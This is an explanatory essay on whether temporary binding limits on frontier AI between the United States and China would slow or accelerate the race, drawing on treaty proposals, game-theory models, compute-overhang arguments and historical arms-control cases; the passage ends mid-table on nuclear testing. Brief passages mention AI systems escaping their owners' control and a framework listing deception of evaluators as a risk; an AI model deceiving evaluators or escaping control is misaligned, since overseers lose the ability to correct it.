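# Do temporary binding limits on frontier AI between rival states slow the race or speed it up?

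## What a temporary limit would bind, and what counts as speeding up a race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Most come from companies in the United States and China, and the two countries compete to have the best. Since 2025, several groups have proposed that these two states agree to hold development back for a time. Such a temporary limit would be a binding agreement between states that restricts AI capability, or the computing power behind it, until a set date or until some condition holds. It could be a cap, which lets work continue below a ceiling, or a pause, which stops all capability research. No such limit was in force by early December 2026. Some researchers expect a limit to remove the reason to race, while others expect it to postpone the race and make it faster once it restarts.

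The disagreement depends on how developers make AI systems more capable. During training, computers adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. This takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the chips and their processing are together called compute. Analysts measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, also takes chips, often the same ones. Because inference is separate from training, a treaty can forbid new training and still leave existing models in use.

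A fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable models over time, because better methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained per unit of compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years achieve what originally took 8×10²⁴ FLOP.

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. Many people who want a limit fear that AI systems could go on to build better AI systems without humans controlling the pace. They call this process "recursive self-improvement" and use "intelligence explosion" for the rapid progress that might follow. The explosion would end in superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

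A treaty could limit chips, training runs, research, or capabilities. Chips are the most tangible of these. Few companies can make them, and a frontier training run needs thousands. Inspectors can count training runs, at least where they can see the chips. Research is harder to limit because it consists of people and ideas. Capabilities are closest to what governments fear, but limiting them requires both sides to agree on how to measure them. The proposals differ mainly in which of the four they limit and which they let grow.

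### The main proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wrote the strictest of the detailed drafts. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Both models mentioned above were trained with more compute than the ban allows, so the draft would forbid companies to repeat training runs they had already completed by 2025.

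The proposed agreement sets no end date. The halt would last until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. It counts as temporary because it would end once that condition is met, though nobody yet knows how to meet it. The authors admit that the agreement would forgo useful AI, cede the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspection, and that the political will for it does not exist. They still insist on a joint halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years.

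A second plan would let capability grow slowly and in view of both sides. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. Its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040; without government action, it would have arrived in 2030.

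In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, they first declare their computing facilities and halt all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under joint supervision. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes the next steps in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. From the early 2030s, existing companies train new models in inspected data centres, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts. It stays there while these models work on making stronger ones safe, and around 2040 development continues past that level. Semafor's short account describes a pause of "a couple of years", although the hold at expert level alone lasts about five.

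While the ceiling limits capability, the stock of chips keeps growing. The authors want that growth because more compute makes it possible to run large models whose reasoning humans can read. They also considered a complete halt, which they call Plan S and which resembles the MIRI draft. They treat it as a serious option but think it would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. Alexander explains that they expect any treaty to fail eventually, as the American-Russian nuclear treaties did, so they want to get the dangerous part of the transition done while the agreement still holds.

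Both plans come from outside the companies, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading American laboratories began to ask for restraint too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September and a second part on November 30. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic had put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a markedly stronger model may help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes him at some length, adds that Anthropic already keeps such models out of that work for 14 days.

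OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a different proposal, a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to the fuller Chinese edition, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to prove that its safeguards suit the next level before moving up to it. The yardstick OpenAI proposed is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult. Two rival governments would face the same difficulty and would trust each other much less than the laboratories do.

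Employees have also applied pressure. According to the same report, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a rush towards self-improving AI.

None of these calls amounts to a temporary limit between states. A company can lengthen or drop its own delay, and an American statute would not bind a Chinese laboratory. As the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, Amodei paired slower development in the September essay with measures to keep the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao thought Beijing would judge the safety benefits and the competitive consequences together. When Reuters asked about the essay on September 14, China's foreign ministry objected to threat narratives and vicious competition but took no position on any particular way of slowing down.

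### Where the governments stand

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which match closely except that the White House, following President Trump's preference, writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". In both texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

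Trump ruled out a slowdown on the same weekend. The United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and gave that lead as his reason for not opening the technology to the other side.

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest agenda for the next summit, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved.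 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said this had nothing to do with the competition for supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

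The competition intensified on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

None of these steps limits AI development. The dialogue exchanges opinions, the incident channel carries warnings, and the military understanding covers who gives an order, however capable the AI system advising them. Export controls restrict an input to development, but one side imposes them on the other to stay ahead, and they do not limit American development. Chinese law does not supply such a limit either. According to Zhao, its binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public. A newer Chinese framework lists self-improvement and the deception of evaluators as risks, but it is non-binding guidance.

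### Four measures of speeding up

People who argue about whether a limit would speed up the race often mean different things by "speed up". Some mean an earlier arrival date, with AI reaching a given capability sooner. Some mean a faster pace, with capability rising more quickly at that date. Others mean that states and companies would commit more resources to getting ahead, including money, chips, electricity and skilled people. Still others mean that they would accept more risks, such as cutting tests short, securing a model's weights poorly, or being willing to sabotage a rival.

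Each measure should be compared with what it would have been over the same period without an agreement. A before-and-after comparison misleads, because AI development may well speed up on its own. If the race were faster in 2036 than in 2029, that alone would not count against a treaty signed in between.

Suppose that without an agreement, AI systems able to take over AI research appear in January 2030 and superintelligence follows twelve months later, in January 2031. Now suppose the two states instead pause AI development for five years when those systems appear, but both keep building data centres. When the pause ends in January 2035, they have so much more compute that the same progress takes three months, and superintelligence arrives in April 2035. The limit has delayed superintelligence by four years and three months, but it has also made the final stage four times as fast, so a government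 would have three months instead of a year to notice trouble and respond.

The other two measures depend on details that the example leaves open. Resources go up if the states build more data centres during the pause than they would have while racing, and down if investors lose interest in chips that laboratories aren't allowed to use for bigger models. Risks could go up or down, because the laboratories have had five more years of safety research but apply it in a three-month sprint.

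A faster pace does not always mean higher risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that pauses. If compute stays fixed, a pause in which the laboratory learns nothing only prolongs its exposure to the dangers of the model it already has. If compute grows during the pause, the laboratory passes later milestones faster and spends less time exposed at each. In the paper's example, an early pause lowers the total risk, and one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that the danger of each step forward grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows more steeply, the faster catch-up could add risk. The assumption seems optimistic to me for a contest between two states, where fear of the other side may shorten every test.

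Even without an agreement, rival states would not necessarily race at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American ones slowed down, and the article concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. If that is right, some of the delay that people credit to a treaty might be possible without one.

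### The two opposed claims

The AI Futures Project argues that a limit slows the race and that, if verified, it would let companies in several countries advance carefully instead of racing in secret as they do now. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic but reach a similar view. They think developers who fear the outcome keep going because others would go on without them, and that only an agreement covering everyone gives them a reason to stop. The small gaps between laboratories lend this some support. Amodei called his own six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. A rule that delayed every competitor by the same six weeks would make it easier for each to be cautious.

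Tom Davidson describes the opposite danger in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Plan A holds back software while chips accumulate. This creates a compute overhang, which is computing power that nobody may use for larger training runs until the limit ends, when anyone can use it immediately. Davidson calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take a couple of weeks. He also sees a danger while the limit is still in force, because a government that believes its rival could win within days has a motive to break the agreement first.

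*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a related effect in a formal model. As compute grows during a pause, a follower that advances in secret needs less time to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In the paper's main calibration, the time needed after 24 months is 48 percent of what it was at the start.

The two camps overlap more than their opposed claims suggest. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends, and its plan calls for destroying data centres if the deal dissolves. Davidson remains sympathetic to Plan A, but he doubts that a government would destroy so much of its own economy to punish a breach. He leans towards the reverse arrangement, at least at first, in which compute stops growing and software improves slowly.

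Much of their remaining disagreement depends on what each expects to happen without a treaty. Davidson grants that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is almost certain to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10 percent, the same stockpile could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

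Other critics doubt that the question will arise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether inspectors could verify such restrictions and whether states would accept the monitoring, and suggests that channeling development may be more feasible than restricting it. Trump objects that a country that is ahead does not want to stand still. Davidson shares a version of this worry, because Plan A would bring China close to the United States in compute and level with it in algorithms, so if the agreement failed, the two would resume the race almost even.

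## Why rival states race, and when a shared limit removes the reason

States can race because they want the benefits of winning, or because they fear what a rival would do if it won. A limit that changes neither motive only postpones the race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when a limit would change those motives.

### Two games with the same moves

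Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back AI development or speed it up. Each cell below shows how good the outcome is for country 1, then for country 2.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 speeds up | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If country 2 holds back, country 1 gets 60 points for holding back too and 66 for speeding up. If country 2 speeds up, country 1 gets 34 for holding back and 50 for speeding up. Country 1 does better by speeding up in both cases, and the same is true for country 2, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. A treaty in which they only promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so both have reason to break it. To hold, the treaty needs a penalty larger than the 6 points a violator gains, and someone able to impose it.

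Now suppose racing is more dangerous, so both countries lose 30 points whenever either of them speeds up, instead of the 10 in the table above.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| Country 1 speeds up | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

The result is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. Each country now does best by matching the other, holding back if the other holds back and racing if it races. A limit between these two countries needs no penalty, but it must make each confident that the other will comply.

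### What restraint requires in RAND's model

The numbers are invented, but the formula comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In the paper's model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline path and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other receives B for adopting the technology later. Countries on the same path have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and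 conflict between great powers. Both countries know and agree on all of this.

In the tables, first place is worth A = 100 points, second place is worth B = 20, and a cautious country has a chance of x = 0.3 of being first against a rival that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Because first place is worth 80 points more than second, that gain is worth 16 points, or (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this value exceeds c, and in an assurance game if c is larger.

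The same quantities show how sure a country must be of its rival's restraint in an assurance game. Holding back always loses a country 16 points, because it either forgoes a head start or concedes one. It avoids c only if the rival holds back as well. If q is the probability that the rival does so, holding back is the better choice when q × c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the 16-point loss. A country therefore has to be more than 53 percent sure that its rival will hold back if c = 30, and more than 16 percent sure if c = 100. At c = 10, racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back.

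A treaty can change several of these terms. Inspection raises q. A fast response to cheating brings x closer to one half, because the cheater gains less of a head start, and a promise to share the benefits narrows the difference between A and B. But if all the terms return to their old values when the limit expires, so does the motive to race. The time gained matters only if it changes the technology or what governments believe about it. However, safety research that lowers c makes a race more tempting as well as less deadly, and could turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

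Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once, and that only the payoffs when AGI arrives count. In the prisoner's dilemma above, lasting restraint is worth 60. A violator gets 66 if AGI arrives before its rival responds and 50 if it doesn't, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival responds exceeds 62.5 percent. Restraint can therefore hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as AGI is some way off and neither side knows which round will be the last. A cap set well short of AGI is easier to sustain than one set just below it, because a violator has further to go to reach AGI.

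Repeated play does not always help states cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In this model, repeated play, weapons breakthroughs and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate. The outcome in both RAND models therefore depends on how large governments believe the shared danger to be.

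There is a little experimental evidence on whether people match their rivals, as they would in an assurance game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. Players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's last move was robust, but the effect of position was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These analyses were unplanned and covered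 individuals who risked only their own winnings, so they are weak evidence about governments, though they fit the idea that visible restraint by one side encourages restraint in the other.

### Arms spending that a limit holds down and then releases

In the games above, countries choose a path but do not build anything up. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who studied the causes of war, described arms races as a process in which each country reacts to what the other has. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* gives his equations as

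dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

where x and y are now the two countries' arms spending, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which it grows. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms out of fear. The constants a and b measure "fatigue", the drag of the economic burden, and g and h stand for standing hostility or goodwill. If fatigue outweighs fear, so that ab is greater than kl, spending settles at a resting point. Otherwise mutual fear can drive it up without end.

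Suppose two identical countries have k = 0.3, a = 0.5 and g = 20. Each country's spending, x, grows at 20 − 0.2x a year and levels off at 100. When both are spending 60, they agree to stay there for five years.

| Year | Spending without a limit | Spending with a five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 85 | 60 |
| 10 | 95 | 85 |
| 15 | 98 | 95 |

The limit delays the growth in spending by five years, but spending still approaches 100, as it would have without the limit. In the year after the limit ends, spending rises by about 7, compared with less than 3 in the same year without it. It nevertheless stays below what it would have been at every later date, so looking only at growth would wrongly suggest that the treaty had set off an arms race.

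The outcome changes if the countries' attitudes toward each other change during the five years. If contact and inspection reduce g from 20 to 12, the resting point falls to 60 and spending stays where the limit held it. If quarrels over compliance raise g to 28, the resting point rises to 140, and spending rises by more than 14 in the first year after the limit ends. If fear grows until k equals a, there is no resting point.

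The countries in Richardson's model respond only to present conditions. They do not prepare for the end of a treaty, they have no prize to win, and they cannot stockpile chips. The equations therefore isolate the effect of holding spending down. A limit that does only this delays the race and makes it briefly faster, but does not make it larger.

### When speed comes at the cost of safety

In a race to build a dangerous technology, a state can also gain speed by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on precautions to improve its chances of winning. The outcome depends heavily on enmity, which runs from 0, when a team does not mind a rival winning, to 1, when it minds that as much as a disaster.

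Every team would gain if all were more careful. In the version of the race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team that does not yet know its place in the race has an expected payoff proportional to the expected safety of the winner. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, the payoff is 0.6 times that safety, so raising safety from 0.4 to 0.8 would double each team's payoff from 0.24 to 0.48. Each team still has a reason to cut its own precautions, and a common limit could help prevent that. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can add to the danger, which is a problem for a treaty between only two states. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although few could have competed at the frontier.

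*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to states that cannot be sure who will win. Each state has a given research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without disaster. Each unit of safety lowers the state's performance in the race by one unit. Decisiveness measures how surely better performance leads to victory. When decisiveness is low, luck matters and a small cut in safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, but when it is very high, the slightest advantage in performance decides the race.

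In that extreme case, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s minus the gap, and its payoff from winning equals that lower safety level. If the follower stays behind, its payoff is (1 − enmity) × s. Overtaking gives the follower a higher payoff once s is greater than the gap divided by enmity, so the leader sets s no higher than that.

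| Gap in capability | Leader's safety at enmity 0.8 | Leader's safety at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Suppose a temporary limit halves the gap between rivals from 0.6 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. At an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster once the race resumes rises from 25 to 62.5 percent. The limit could offset this by also halving enmity, or by improving safety methods so that a unit of safety takes only half a unit off performance. With those methods, the follower would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader could stay as careful as before despite the smaller gap. A limit that brings rivals closer therefore makes the race that follows more dangerous unless it also produces a comparable gain in trust or in safety methods.

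*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, each state can deploy the technology it has or wait until it understands it better. A hostile follower whose immature technology has a fair chance of working may gamble on it before the leader wins. If that follower catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and has less reason to gamble, so a tie is safer than a gap. If the follower is weak or only moderately hostile, it waits while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

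The two results differ because only one model lets states wait. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states make a single choice with fixed capabilities, so near-equals have a strong incentive to undercut each other. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that waits may reach a version that works safely. For the United States and China, where enmity is high and the follower is capable, a narrower gap could slow the race if both expect safe methods soon, or cause a sprint if they don't. The most worrying limit would be one that brings a follower with no hope of winning just close enough to make a gamble worthwhile. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back.

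Through treaty inspections, each side also learns how advanced the other is. This can calm them if they are far apart, but if they are close, they cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is high, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than each side knowing only its own, and when decisiveness is low, it is safer. Their example of harmful ignorance is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

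A technology can become more decisive as it matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States made its work secret and sped it up. By the same reasoning, states should find it easier to agree on a limit on AI while nobody knows how to build superintelligence than once laboratories can see how to do it.

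All these models let each competitor choose its own pace or level of care. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the effect of a common rule that sets the pace. In the model, three laboratories move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute they use for capability research extends this to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4 percent. If a rule instead makes each laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety but leaves speed free, the risk falls only to about 54 percent. One laboratory slowing down alone also achieves much less than the common limit, because its rivals only partly follow.

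The figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories choose to put half their compute into research. His rule also lasts for the whole dangerous period, and the race would resume if a treaty expired halfway through.

Even so, a short halt might have lasting effects. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is a risk only when capability is ahead of it. Two equally advanced firms can both pause voluntarily while that gap is small, but they race once it grows past a certain size. A temporary limit that held capability still while safety caught up could bring the gap back below that size, and the firms might then restrain themselves after the limit ended. This works only if the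 hazard is high enough; otherwise, the firms race anyway.

### Who gains from a freeze

RAND's model treats the two countries as equals, but a real agreement would have a leader and a follower. The leader fears that the follower will catch up. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts Vice President Vance's worry that if the United States paused, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The follower fears that a freeze would lock it into second place, perhaps while the leader kept its export controls in force.

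Which fear is justified depends on the form of the limit. A rule that freezes each country at its own level preserves the gap, while a shared cap near the leader's current level lets the follower catch up. If Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, they could do so well before a two-year limit ended.

Either kind of limit can still benefit both countries. With A = 100, B = 20 and c = 10 as before, suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of being first without a treaty. For each country, a percentage point of its chance of being first is worth 0.8 points. Avoiding the race saves each country 10 points, which makes up for losing 12.5 percentage points. The leader should therefore accept any treaty that leaves it at least a 57.5 percent chance, and the follower should accept any that gives the leader no more than 82.5 percent.

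That range shrinks if both countries are optimistic. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning an open race at 80 percent, and the follower puts its own at 40 percent. The leader then wants at least 67.5 percent, and the follower will concede at most 72.5. If the limit is temporary and avoids only half the cost of racing, no division is acceptable to both, because the leader wants at least 73.75 percent and the follower will concede at most 66.25. Under a short treaty, both countries risk their positions but get only part of the safety that would make the risk worthwhile. They also disagree easily about who is ahead and by how much. Trump estimates that America leads by a year or more, which is roughly twice ChinaTalk's estimate.

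Compensation can widen the range of cases in which rival states accept a limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons gave up a race they were losing in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. North Korea, which was more hostile, went ahead with a weapon. China is much closer to the frontier in AI than most of those states were in nuclear weapons, so it would probably ask for more in return.

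### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should oppose the race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. But a system able to overpower a great military would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. A rival that saw it coming might go to war to stop it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game (they call it a "trust dilemma") and that even quite imperfect verification could sustain restraint.

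One of their examples shows what this depends on. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence and that, if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build one. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. To make the decision depend on what China does, suppose that a state scores 1 if it wins with the system under control and 0 if control fails or the rival wins. Suppose also that a state racing alone always comes first and that two racing states have equal chances.

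A state that values a world without superintelligence at nearly 1 will prefer joint restraint to racing alone, even if the danger is only 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman assume security-minded states of this kind, and they are right that such states face an assurance game. A state that wants supremacy and values such a world at only 0.7 will race alone unless the danger exceeds 30 percent. Below that threshold, it faces a prisoner's dilemma.

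Verification also has to be better than Katzke and Futerman suggest when the danger is modest. If the danger is 10 percent, even the security-minded state should hold back only if it is at least 82 percent sure that its rival is doing the same, because it loses everything if it is wrong. At 50 percent, it needs to be only 33 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and domestic tyranny to the 10 percent, which lowers the required confidence. But governments will act on those risks only if they believe in them. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as insisting that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users. A government that believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, however large the danger really is.

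*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly on the ground that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. This is harmful in an assurance game, because each new investment gives the other side a reason to doubt that its rival will hold back. A limit that both sides observe for a few years could instead build the confidence that the next agreement needs.

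### If there is no finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development is not a race, because it has no end point at which one country has won and knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI revealed little about how o1, its first model built to reason at length, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. Countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those leads depended on factories and practical skill that rivals could not copy from a paper.

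If they are right, A and B are close together and a head start is worth little. Both states are then less tempted to break a limit, and the leader gives up less by signing one. Gan's model supports this reasoning. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, so a lead still has some value.

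The main exception is AI that improves itself, which could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone copied it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish, and limited chips and electricity would hold the leader back while others caught up. Their argument is weakest if a badly designed limit leaves a compute overhang, a stock of chips not yet used for frontier training, because chips would then no longer hold the leader back once the limit ended. In the weeks-long intelligence explosion that Davidson fears, even a small lead could be decisive, so the limit could make it possible to win the race outright when it wasn't before.

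## The rush before a limit takes effect

Treaties take months or years to negotiate, so laboratories and chip buyers would probably see a limit coming and have time to train models and buy chips before it starts. A treaty rarely undoes finished work, so a model trained the day before the limit starts may stay in use even if training an identical one a day later would be illegal. If the treaty bases each country's chip allowance on what the country already has, buying chips early also raises that allowance. A fixed ceiling, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would remove the incentive to buy chips for a larger allowance, but laboratories would still have reason to train models before the limit starts.

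The talks can also encourage a build-up. A government may start a programme partly to have something to give up, a bargaining chip. American officials defended missile defence partly on these grounds before SALT I, and the United States offered up unfinished battleships before the Washington Naval Treaty. A half-built data centre could serve the same purpose. But a bargaining chip works only if the rival believes the programme will otherwise go ahead, so the government has to spend real money on it. If the talks fail, the programme remains, along with contractors and officials who want to finish it.

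### How the baseline date changes the incentive

Suppose two countries each hold 100,000 AI chips when talks open, and each wants 40,000 more. Suppliers can deliver 20,000 to each country during the talks at the ordinary price of 3 points a chip, and another 20,000 at that price afterwards. A country that wants the second batch during the talks must pay 4.5 points a chip. Each chip is worth 1 point to its owner during the talks and 5 points over the life of the treaty.

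Without a treaty, each country buys one batch of chips now and one later, because buying the second batch later gains 2 points a chip and buying it now gains only 1.5. If the treaty lets each country keep whatever it holds at signature, neither can buy the second batch later, so both buy it now. If the treaty allows only what each country held when the talks opened, each must switch off any chips it has bought since then. Those chips would cost 3 points each and yield 1, so neither country buys any.

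| | Chips per country during the talks | Chips per country under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 120,000 | 140,000 |
| Allowance based on holdings at signature | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Allowance based on holdings when talks opened | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With the later baseline, both countries end up with as many chips as they would have had without a treaty, but sooner. Each pays extra to buy early and gains no advantage over the other. The earlier baseline restrains purchases even before the treaty takes effect.

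That restraint depends on both countries believing that negotiators will keep the earlier date. If the expected alternative is the signature date, ordinary purchases become worthwhile again once the chance of keeping the earlier date falls below 60 percent, and the rush returns below 30 percent. The country whose chip holdings have grown fastest since the earlier date has the strongest reason to argue for a later one. An early date also requires both sides to accept the same records of past holdings, which is difficult if companies have smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Even if a treaty makes a country switch off chips, its researchers keep what they learned by using them.

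### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers did not resume for almost three years. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests each year.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
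| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |

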